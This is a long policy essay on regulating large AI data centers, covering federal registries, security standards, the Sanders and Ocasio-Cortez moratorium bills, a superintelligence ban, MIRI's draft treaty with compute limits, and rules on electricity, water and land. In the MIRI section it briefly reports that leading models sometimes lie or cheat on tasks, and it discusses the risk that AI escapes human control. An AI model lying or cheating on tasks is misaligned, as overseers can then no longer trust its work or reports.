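The 2023 order did not lead to a federal inspection program, but the Defense Production Act would have provided a legal basis for one. BIS noted in the Federal Register that the act lets the president inspect a person's "premises or property" as well as books and records. BIS's proposal relied on the same provision but didn't set up any visits.

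### The security argument

A large campus can also need protection even if the models it runs are safe. It may hold the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The campus contains thousands of advanced chips and depends on cooling and electrical equipment that attackers could disrupt.

WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), an October client alert from the law firm, calls American data centers distinctively attractive targets for foreign adversaries. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it. In October, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, and the stores had to throw away food. A data center's cooling also depends on control systems,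 and a failure there could shut down the chips. Amazon Web Services is a general cloud business, so the March strikes are evidence of the wartime danger to data centers in general, not to AI campuses specifically.

Existing federal rules cover part of this. WilmerHale highlights government reviews of foreign investment and property purchases, Justice Department limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls. All three depend on a foreign connection, and none sets a general standard for how well an American company must guard its own campus. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer order, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to work with companies on AI security and on protecting American intellectual property from adversaries.

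A size threshold could make that cooperation mandatory, with stricter requirements for larger sites. Belfield uses five security levels from the research organization RAND. At the third, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable governments. He wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third. A law could require the third level for sites above one capacity and the fourth or fifth for sites above a higher one, perhaps with help from the intelligence agencies.

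How well a size-based standard would work depends on the threat. Size is a fairly good guide to the damage from sabotage, because an attack on a campus with a million H100-equivalents disables more computing power than an attack on a small one. It is a worse guide to the risk of theft, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If the developer also runs that model at 20 smaller sites, a thief can choose the one with the weakest security. To protect weights, the standard would have to apply wherever a company keeps them, including sites below the threshold.

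### Trade secrets and new targets

Operators can object that a registry would create a security risk. A spy who stole the government's list of the country's most important AI sites, with their capacity and defenses, would know which ones to target. A competitor could also learn a lot from a company's expansion plans. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

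The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing information it collects this way unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. S. 5616 also required the new office to have procedures for protecting sensitive information. Such rules can stop officials from publishing a company's secrets, but a foreign intelligence service could still hack the database.

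The risk from a breach depends on what the registry contains. The locations and estimated capacity of the largest campuses are already public, so an attacker would learn little from a registry with only those facts. The 2024 proposal would have gone much further by collecting details of how companies protected their training runs and weights. Supporters could keep the registry short and have inspectors examine security plans at the site, without copying them into a government database. Officials would find it harder to compare companies, but a breach would expose much less.

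Reporting rules could also reduce customers' privacy. In a letter about an earlier version of SB 1047, EFF (2024), a digital rights group, objected that cluster operators would have to collect personal information and make records available to the state for seven years. The final bill kept the seven-year requirement but let operators limit the personal details they collected, for example by accepting a company's contact information instead of an individual's. The duty applied only to customers with enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would have affected few private individuals.

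### Reports without power to act

The harder objection is that reporting may change nothing, because a government could know where something might go wrong without doing anything to prevent it. BIS could have learned up to six months in advance that a company was about to acquire an enormous cluster, but its proposal gave it no power to delay the project. S. 5616 would have punished owners who failed to register a data center, but it imposed no further duty on the site itself after registration.

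Supporters can reply that information is useful before officials have the power to act on it. Legislators who want to set a security standard or a cap need to know how many sites it would affect, and officials responding to an accident need to know whom to call. Officials can also compare a registry with developers' reports on training to find false statements. These benefits are real, and they don't have to be large to justify a few hundred hours of work a year per company. They are still modest compared with preventing a dangerous training run, which is what many supporters of regulation want.

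The government would need some way to make operators comply. SB 1047 would have required operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing, though its section on computing clusters didn't give the attorney general a general power to order a shutdown. Belfield would make access to advanced chips conditional on following the rules, so a company that hid a training run or refused an inspection could not buy the next generation of chips. BIS's rule of November 2026 puts similar pressure on foreign data centers. Withholding chips would work less well on American companies that design their own. The government would have to restrict the manufacture or installation of those companies' chips, or get the power to stop work at the site.

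## The case for freezing or capping AI computing capacity

Supporters of a freeze want the government to stop work at large AI sites before anyone has broken a rule. They argue that if AI is advancing faster than safety research, a registry of campuses would only record the problem as it grew, while a limit on new computing power would give more time for safety research and legislation.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that safety work is behind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They point out that users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and that models sometimes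 lie or cheat on tasks. Controlling a superintelligence should be much harder than fixing these faults. Progress has also sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in a period ending in October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This evidence doesn't establish how long a freeze would have to last, but Scher and colleagues think it could be decades.

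People who accept this argument could still choose to restrain something other than buildings and chips, but the case for starting with them is that a campus is easy to see and slow to build. Nobody can copy a gigawatt of chips and cooling equipment the way a thief can copy model weights onto a portable drive or a researcher can explain a better algorithm in an email. Officials can see whether construction has stopped. If a later government lifts the freeze too early, companies still need time to build, which gives others a chance to object. There would be no such delay if a company had only promised to test its models, because it could break that promise overnight.

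### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as S. 4214 on March 25. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced in June as H.R. 9442, contains the same duties. Sanders argued in his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that Congress was "way behind" in understanding AI and its effects.

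From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data center. The bill roughly defines this as a site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or one above 20 MW with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips often need. Finished sites could keep running, but work would stop on projects under way, including Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and the rest of Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

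The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies that prevent job losses;
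- new or upgraded AI data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject each project;
- these sites receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

Only the condition on product approval deals directly with the danger that AI will escape human control. If Congress passed an excellent safety law but no law on job losses, the conditions for ending the freeze would not be met. Congress could still repeal the freeze, because one Congress can't bind the next, so the list of conditions is mainly a statement of what the sponsors want in return for ending it. The list also makes the bill attractive to people with quite different worries, such as electricity bills or automation, but someone who wants a freeze only for safety has to accept the sponsors' labor and environmental program too.

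The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on AI data centers, covering each site's energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs, financing and agreements with utilities. The bill sets no fines, but to check this information and enforce the freeze, the department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

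These are stronger inspection powers than BIS proposed to use in 2024, but the public would learn little about AI from the required reports. The list of required information does not include the number of chips, their computing capacity, the customers or the training runs. The report on Colossus 2 would include the site's noise level, for example, but might not show whether SpaceXAI had trained a new model there. The department could ask for more, since the list is a minimum.

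The last part of the bill is meant to keep companies from moving computing power abroad. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American freeze. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first. Britain and Japan, which current export controls treat differently from China, would face the same ban as China. With upgrades frozen at home and exports blocked, American chip companies would have few lawful buyers for new AI hardware.

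Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors for the House version, all Democrats. By the end of August, neither bill had moved beyond referral to committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Since the November elections, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the House's progressive caucus, has talked about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would restrict research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, rather than construction. Casar thinks some Republicans might support it, Reason reported.

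### Maine's vetoed pause

Maine came closer to a freeze than Congress did. In April 2026 its legislature passed a pause until November 2027 on new data centers of at least 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Mills thought a pause was reasonable but objected that the legislature had made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay that residents there supported.

The veto is therefore weak evidence that freezes are unpopular, but it illustrates a practical difficulty. A general freeze blocks the projects a town wants along with the ones it fears, so legislators come under pressure to make exceptions. S. 4214 would give communities a right to approve or reject projects, but only after the freeze ended, so a town like Jay could not approve a project it wanted until then.

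### The superintelligence bill

In September 2026 Sanders and Casar introduced another bill, which targets AI systems directly. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. The summary lists no provision on data centers or site size. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). About 5,000 H100s could perform that many in a month at 40 percent of their top 8-bit speed, so the pause could affect a developer using a small fraction of one building at Abilene.

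The bill might still affect large campuses more than a construction freeze would. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explained that the bill would also prohibit any system with one of several "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions. Another such trait is the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do this, so Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. On that reading, SpaceXAI could keep adding chips at Colossus 2 but could not run its best models there.

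Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill but that it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### MIRI's draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues think a freeze has to be international. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft agreement would start with the United States and China, which would try to bring in nearly every other country.

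The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. It sets a lower limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer was using only approved methods. Smaller runs would have no oversight.

Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose a limit they consider cautious, 10^24 operations. Some well-known models have already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 4 × 10^24. They expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below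 current levels, since it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The agreement would enforce these limits partly through the hardware. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few private individuals would own that many. The number also has to be low enough that an illegal training run on unmonitored chips would take too long to be useful. Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations per second would need:

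10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 126 million seconds, or 4 years

With 8-bit numbers, the chips could do it in about two years. Repeating the training of Grok 4 with 16-bit numbers would take them about 2,000 years. But they could finish a run of 10^22 operations, the level at which approval becomes necessary, in about two weeks, so the hardware limit gives much less protection against runs of that size. Governments would have to find those runs in other ways.

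One rack of 72 GB200s has the computing capacity of about 180 H100s, or 11 times the limit of 16. With chips as efficient as those at Abilene, 16 H100-equivalents need about 18 kilowatts, including cooling, which is roughly a thousandth of the 20 MW in S. 4214. This weakens the argument that hardware is easy to see. A satellite can photograph a campus under construction but not three servers in an office basement. To find clusters that small, Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence agencies, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections.

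The draft does not cap the size of a campus, however, and MIRI is less worried about large campuses with on-site inspectors than about small clusters that go uninspected. The draft would let operators keep running existing models and would move scattered chips into monitored facilities, so some sites might grow.

The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken its limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without approval. The maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years, and regulators would then be trying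 to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a long halt work.

Two parts of the plan look weaker now than in 2025. The draft focuses on training and mostly leaves inference alone, which works only if countries stop before anyone has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, Scher and colleagues say, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. If Sanders and Casar are right that current models can already automate research, that point has arrived. Political support for a halt also looks weaker. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to one, and in September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. MIRI proposes starting with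 smaller steps, such as sharing information, and having the full agreement ready if governments become more worried.

### A limit on operations per second

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposed looser limits of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The training limit is a thousand times MIRI's, and Grok 4's training would have fallen within it.

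The limit on speed addresses a gap in rules that count only the computation used in training. A developer can often get better results from a finished model by running it longer on each problem or by having many copies work together. A cap on operations per second restricts how much of this the developer can do at once, even with a legally trained model.

Executive Order 14110 used the same figure as a reporting threshold, whereas Aguirre proposes it as a cap. At 8-bit precision, Colossus 2 can perform about 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second, or 29 times the limit. It could still be legal if it served many separate systems, each below the cap. Regulators would therefore need to know how an operator divides its chips among models, which they can't learn from the size of the campus. They would also need a rule for when many copies of one model count as a single system.

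### Existing sites and newer chips

A freeze on construction would leave today's powerful campuses in place. If all the chips at Colossus 2 worked on one job at 40 percent of their top 8-bit speed, they could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about five days. In a year, they could complete a training run about 70 times as large. S. 4214 would not prevent such runs, so developers could keep training more capable models for some time after it took effect.

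Better algorithms would also continue to help AI companies. At Epoch AI's doubling time of seven months, the largest campus grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of three. If these rates are a fair guide, a construction freeze would stop one of two about equally important sources of progress. A chip shortage would probably slow work on algorithms too, because researchers need chips to test them, but the companies could move chips from serving customers to research, and S. 4214 would let them.

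The bill bans upgrades to keep operators from adding computing capacity by putting new chips in old buildings. The ban is needed because the increase can be large. With chips as efficient as those at Abilene, New Carlisle could have about 1.28 million H100-equivalents on the same power, a 57 percent increase without any new buildings, though Amazon would probably have to replace the air cooling as well. But the bill does not define "upgrading." Operators replace broken chips all the time, and after a few years the only replacements on sale may be faster. Officials would have to decide whether a repair that adds computing power is an upgrade, and the required reports would not include a chip count for comparison.

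People who want a halt also disagree about whether it is safe to leave the chips in place. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that still had the hardware could break the agreement and quickly start a large training run. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more, which would give other countries time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose the milder plan because it preserves the use of existing AI, and they hope that inspections and a credible threat of enforcement will be enough. Their plan gives up much of the advantage of a physical limit, which is that it is slow to undo.

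### Construction abroad

The most common objection to an American freeze is that companies would build somewhere else. The export ban in S. 4214 is a serious answer for companies that depend on American chips. But it would not affect Chinese chips installed in China, and it would encourage other countries to buy Chinese chips. American customers could also still rent computing power from foreign sites that already have the hardware.

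The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, but both men made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. Their position is closer to MIRI's than to a freeze that starts in one country. Casar has heard the same concern about other countries raised against the superintelligence bill's domestic pause. Roll Call reported the reply that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules in general, but it doesn't address China.

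The case for a freeze depends on which danger one fears. A freeze at home that lasts more than about six months would do more harm than good if the danger is that a rival country will have stronger AI. But if the danger is that any company that builds superintelligence will lose control of it, a freeze in the leading country delays the first chance of disaster, even if only by those months. Sanders could add that the United States would have more credibility in asking China to stop if the United States had stopped first. However, there is little evidence about how China would respond, and a freeze that any new Congress can repeal would be a rather weak signal.

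### Harmless uses

Most of what AI campuses do does not pose the dangers that supporters of a freeze fear. Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) argues that AI companies earn money by selling services that are worth more to customers than their price, so a freeze would hurt ordinary users as well as rich owners. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans competes for the same chips as a company training a frontier model. If demand grows while supply stays fixed, prices will rise, and the hospital may be the one priced out. Companies that already own large campuses would also face less competition from new companies.

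Sanders answers that the moratorium would give the country time to work out how to make AI "safe and effective," and existing services could continue in the meantime. The drawbacks would be modest if the freeze lasted a year but large if Congress took a decade to meet the bill's conditions.

MIRI's draft handles this problem better because it restricts large training runs instead of all new capacity. It also lets the international authority make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But it requires far more intrusive supervision, since inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing. Critics worry that governments could abuse such powers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think it is smaller than the risk of letting perhaps one to ten people at a private company control superintelligence.

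## The case for rules based on electricity, water and land

Officials can regulate a campus's effects on its neighbors without knowing what it computes. A gigawatt of demand strains the power grid whether the chips are training a frontier model or recommending videos. People who take this view want size to trigger rules because they see size as the harm itself, or close to it, rather than as a clue to what an AI model might do. Their argument doesn't depend on any opinion about AI risk, and some of their rules would apply equally to a steel mill.

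This view also has the most support in existing law. Texas, the European Union and the Netherlands already have size thresholds that apply to data centers, while none of the American proposals to register or freeze large AI sites is in force.

### What a large campus does to its surroundings

Electricity is the clearest case. A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so its operator plans for the hours of highest demand. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW. These figures appear in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. One Ohio utility expected new customers to nearly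 triple its peak by 2032. Such forecasts may be too high, because developers sometimes ask several utilities to supply the same project. But a developer can build a data center in a year or two, often before a utility can build the power lines for it.

The effect on household bills is harder to isolate. Castor (2026), a Florida congresswoman, said in a speech, *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, that bills had risen by more than 18 percent on average in a year and a half. That increase includes other utility costs, such as fuel and storm repairs. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) cite a projection that demand from data centers will raise prices by another 25 percent in some places over five years.

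A new campus doesn't necessarily raise electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must recover 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a campus buys another 2 billion, an average draw of about 230 MW, and the utility has capacity to spare, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility instead needs new plants and lines that cost $300 million a year, the fixed cost rises to 10.8 cents, and households pay more unless the utility charges the campus for the upgrades.

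The same Senate bill cites an Energy Department projection that hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies run, will consume 16 to 33 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. That is roughly what 550,000 to 1.1 million Americans use at home, at 80 gallons a day per person. The amount is small for the whole country, but one campus could still be a serious problem for a dry town with a few wells.

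The heat a site gives off is easy to estimate from its electricity use. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power, spread over its 1,200 acres, comes to about 210 watts per square meter at full load. Sunlight there averages roughly 170 watts per square meter over the year, including nights. How much warmer the neighbors' streets will be also depends on the wind and the cooling equipment, so it can't be estimated from these figures alone.

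Noise grows slowly with size. Doubling the number of identical fans adds 3 decibels, and ten times as many add 10, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Doubling the distance cuts the noise by about 6 decibels in open air. A small data center next to a bedroom can therefore sound louder there than a gigawatt campus a mile away. Land use is closer to proportional to power. The New Carlisle campus should eventually draw 2.2 GW and would then use about half an acre per megawatt, not counting land elsewhere for power plants and lines.

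Megawatts are a good measure of the load on the grid but only a rough guide to other burdens, such as water use and noise. The cooling loop at Abilene recirculates its water, so a much smaller site that cools by evaporation could use more. A rule meant to protect a river should therefore be based on gallons of water used, and a rule about noise should set a decibel limit at the property line.

Operators often respond to these concerns with efficiency figures. In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) examined sustainability reporting by Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and the data center company Equinix. The companies described better efficiency and cleaner electricity, but no limit on their total demand. If a campus improves its PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 while doubling its IT power from 100 to 200 MW, its total power rises from 140 to 240 MW. This is a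 good reason to write thresholds in total megawatts instead of efficiency ratios. Gujral and colleagues would go further and require anyone who wants more data centers to show that expansion reduces total burdens. Few new factories or hospitals could pass that test, so in practice it would be close to a freeze on new data centers.

### Who pays for the grid

The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, deals with costs like the $300 million in the example above. It would require state regulators to consider a standard under which customers with a peak demand of 100 MW or more at one site pay the full extra cost of the plants and lines that serve them. The standard also calls for financial assurances, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Without them, other customers could have to pay for a substation that the utility built for a campus the developer later canceled.

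The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 on September 16, 2026. Two weeks later it stalled in the Senate, where a procedural vote of 57 to 43 fell short of the 60 votes needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The bill would have required states to start considering the standard within a year and finish within two, but allowed them to reject it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the bill "toothless" and wanted to make the payments mandatory. His Republican counterpart, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before an election. Neither leader disputed that data centers should pay, and the argument was mostly about whether the duty should be binding.

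FERC can act without a new law, but only on part of the problem, because states set the rates that households and businesses pay. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their terms for "large loads." It provisionally defined these as new commercial or industrial customers that:

- have a peak demand of 50 MW or more at a single site;
- connect to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts, far above the voltage of the lines along an ordinary street;
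- are not part of a "co-location arrangement," in which the customer connects directly to a power plant's own equipment.

FERC suggested that applicants pay a non-refundable fee and make financial commitments that grow as a project advances. In return, they would receive a study of the necessary grid upgrades within 60 to 90 days. FERC was also concerned that PJM didn't require hourly forecasts and live data from large loads, or equipment to disconnect them remotely in an emergency.

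The orders would miss two of the three largest AI campuses even if those sites were new. They do not apply to the main Texas grid or to utilities outside the regional markets, including most of the Southeast (National Law Review, *FERC Issues Show Cause Order on Large Load Interconnection Reforms*, 2026). The Abilene campus is on the Texas grid, and the Memphis campus gets its power through the Tennessee Valley Authority, which is outside those markets. Only the New Carlisle campus is in one of the six regional markets.

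In October FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to curtail large loads that had no matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. The grid operators filed their proposals on large loads on November 16. PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

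Texas has gone furthest with Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed on June 20, 2025. According to the law firm Bracewell (2025), the law sets a threshold of 75 MW and lets the state's utility commission choose a lower one. It also includes study fees and rules for sharing the cost of connections. Utility Dive reported that when the grid operator has to order blackouts, data centers and other large, non-critical users must accept cuts too. A House committee's version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6* (2025), set the minimum study fee at $100,000, which is negligible compared with the $31.2 billion capital cost of Abilene. That version's requirements to prove control of the land and put up security for new lines would do more to discourage speculative applications.

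### Reports, permits and bans

Other rules are meant to inform the public or give it a say. H.R. 9183, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026, would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 MW. Its Senate counterpart is S. 4727, the bill with the findings on prices and water. Operators would report on electricity, water, pollution of air and water, noise, light and electronic waste to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would publish what it could. An operator whose report was six months late could face a penalty based on the size of its sites and the length of the delay.

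A 2024 version of the bill left reporting voluntary. The new version is still in committee, but mandatory reporting has a better chance in the House than before because Barragán sits on its Energy and Commerce Committee and Democrats take control in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Since 2024, the EU has required reports at a much lower threshold, 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centers that size or larger must report yearly on measures including floor area, energy, water, waste heat and data traffic. The directive also requires operators of sites above 1 megawatt to use their waste heat, for example to warm nearby buildings, unless they can show that this isn't feasible.

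Virginia, which has 398 active data centers and 287 more planned, may give local governments more control over them. Governor Abigail Spanberger's 2027 agenda would require local approval for any data center that uses more than 25 MW, regardless of earlier approvals, and would ban non-disclosure agreements that keep local officials from discussing projects. A separate bill would make operators disclose their ownership, water use and energy use or risk fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Giella (2026) in *America's biggest data center state faces new regulation*.

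In 2022, after a dispute over a campus that Meta wanted to build on farmland at Zeewolde, the Dutch government temporarily stopped municipalities from allowing new hyperscale data centers. It later made the restriction permanent, with exceptions for two areas in the north. The restriction applies only to data centers that both occupy more than 10 hectares (25 acres) and have an electrical capacity of at least 70 MW. A developer could therefore avoid it by building a dense 200 MW site on 9 hectares. That exemption makes sense in a rule about the landscape but not in one about the grid.

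Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would use size to regulate security instead. Data centers with at least 1 MW of IT capacity would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The threshold would be 10 MW for a data center that a company runs only for its own use.

### Why the numbers differ

| Jurisdiction and rule | Threshold | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 | 500 kW of IT power | Yearly report on energy, water and heat | In force |
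| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 MW of IT capacity, or 10 MW for a company's own use | Manage security risks, report incidents | Introduced November 2025 |
| Virginia, governor's agenda | 25 MW | Local approval | Proposed for 2027 |
| US, FERC orders | 50 MW, above 69 kV | Study, data and cost rules for new connections | Grid operators filed proposals November 2026 |
| US, H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | More than 50 MW | Yearly environmental report | Introduced June 2026 |
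| Netherlands, planning rules | More than 10 hectares and at least 70 MW | No new sites outside two areas | In force |
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW, or lower if the regulator chooses | Disclosure, fees, cuts in emergencies | Law since June 2025 |
| US, H.R. 9340 | 100 MW | States consider charging the full cost of upgrades | Passed House, blocked in Senate |

The highest threshold is 200 times the lowest because the burdens that the rules address begin at different sizes. The EU wants statistics on a whole industry, and a yearly form costs little, so it can include small sites. Britain wants to protect the hospitals and banks that depend on data centers, and a 1 MW site can have many customers. The threshold is higher for private data centers, partly because a company suffers most of the damage when its own data center fails.

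The American grid rules apply to customers large enough that a single one can force a utility to build new infrastructure. The Texas committee's version based its 75 MW threshold on the size of loads that "significantly impact transmission needs" on the state's grid. A 75 MW load might be easy to supply beside a large power plant but impossible to supply at the end of a rural line, so FERC let each region set its own threshold.

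The exact figures are also compromises. The Energy Department first proposed 20 MW for the federal grid rules, the same size at which the S. 4214 moratorium could apply, while some commenters wanted as much as 250 MW. The National Law Review described FERC's 50 MW threshold as high enough to single out energy-intensive projects but low enough to include small and medium-sized ones already in development. A 50 MW site affects a grid about as much as a 49 MW one. A slightly wrong threshold does little harm when it triggers a study or a report, but it matters much more in the Netherlands, where a site on the wrong side of it can't be built.

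### The industry's reply

Large AI companies don't oppose all of these rules. Amazon, Microsoft, Crusoe and others told FERC that clear study procedures, financial commitments or penalties would discourage speculative requests, which delay serious projects. Cloud companies also joined President Trump's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which H.R. 9340 would partly write into law.

Their objections are stronger on cost and delay. Data centers bring Virginia an estimated 74,000 jobs and add $9.1 billion a year to its economy, according to a state audit commission that Giella cites. A county that turns a project away loses its share of both. But Giella also reports that Virginia's tax breaks for data centers had cost nearly $2 billion by the end of 2025, a period in which the state gained only 1,610 new jobs. The two job figures aren't directly comparable, because the first estimates all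 the jobs the industry supports and the second counts only new ones. Virginia has since ended the tax break and put a $600 million annual tax on data centers' electricity.

Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, who lives among Virginia's data centers, asked whether new rules would improve residents' lives or just slow construction. Noise limits and charges for grid upgrades would improve their lives. Virginia's plan for local approval is harder to defend, because a second vote doesn't by itself reduce noise, and a company could lose a project after spending heavily on it under a valid permit.

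The industry can also ask for equal treatment with other large power users. A chemical plant and a data center that each draw 100 MW need the same power lines. FERC's definition covers both. H.R. 9340 originally did too, but committee leaders narrowed it to data centers, a change that could anger the industry, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*. A Senate version published by Sen. Husted's office (2026) is also limited to sites that use electricity mainly for computing.

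Supporters of special rules answer that data centers arrive faster than other customers, cluster in a few places and can change their demand very quickly. These differences are real and justify extra studies and monitoring equipment, but they don't justify charging only data centers for upgrades, since a factory that needs a new substation shifts costs onto households in the same way. A law that applied to every customer above 100 MW would be fairer and would protect households better, though it might lose the votes of legislators from manufacturing districts.

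### Could these rules help with AI oversight?

The three largest AI campuses exceed every power threshold in the table. An agency that wanted a registry of such sites could therefore start with records that other officials already have or soon will. Utilities know where a planned site is, how much power the operator wants and when. Texas utilities also learn about backup generators, and planning offices hold building plans and cost estimates. Much of this information exists before the operator installs any chips, so it could give AI regulators months or years of warning.

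The early records are unreliable, though. If a developer asks three utilities for 1 GW each but intends to build one campus, the applications total 3 GW. Texas requires customers to disclose similar requests within the state, but not requests in Oklahoma. FERC suggested that applicants tell PJM about similar pending requests.

Utilities have no reason to ask which chips a customer will install, what it will compute or who will rent the capacity. Colossus 2 has 20 percent more IT power than New Carlisle but 80 percent more computing capacity, and no one could tell why from an electricity bill. Virginia's ownership disclosure would help where a developer uses a shell company, but the owner of a building may not be the company training models in it.

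H.R. 9183 comes closer to collecting what an AI regulator needs, though perhaps unintentionally. It doesn't cover chip counts or customers, but EPA's reporting guidelines would have to include "performance per watt" as well as electricity use and capacity. Multiplying performance per watt by IT power gives computing capacity. For example, if Abilene reported 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt and 824 MW of IT power, its capacity would be about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. This would work only if EPA chose a performance measure that suits AI chips and had operators report IT power separately.

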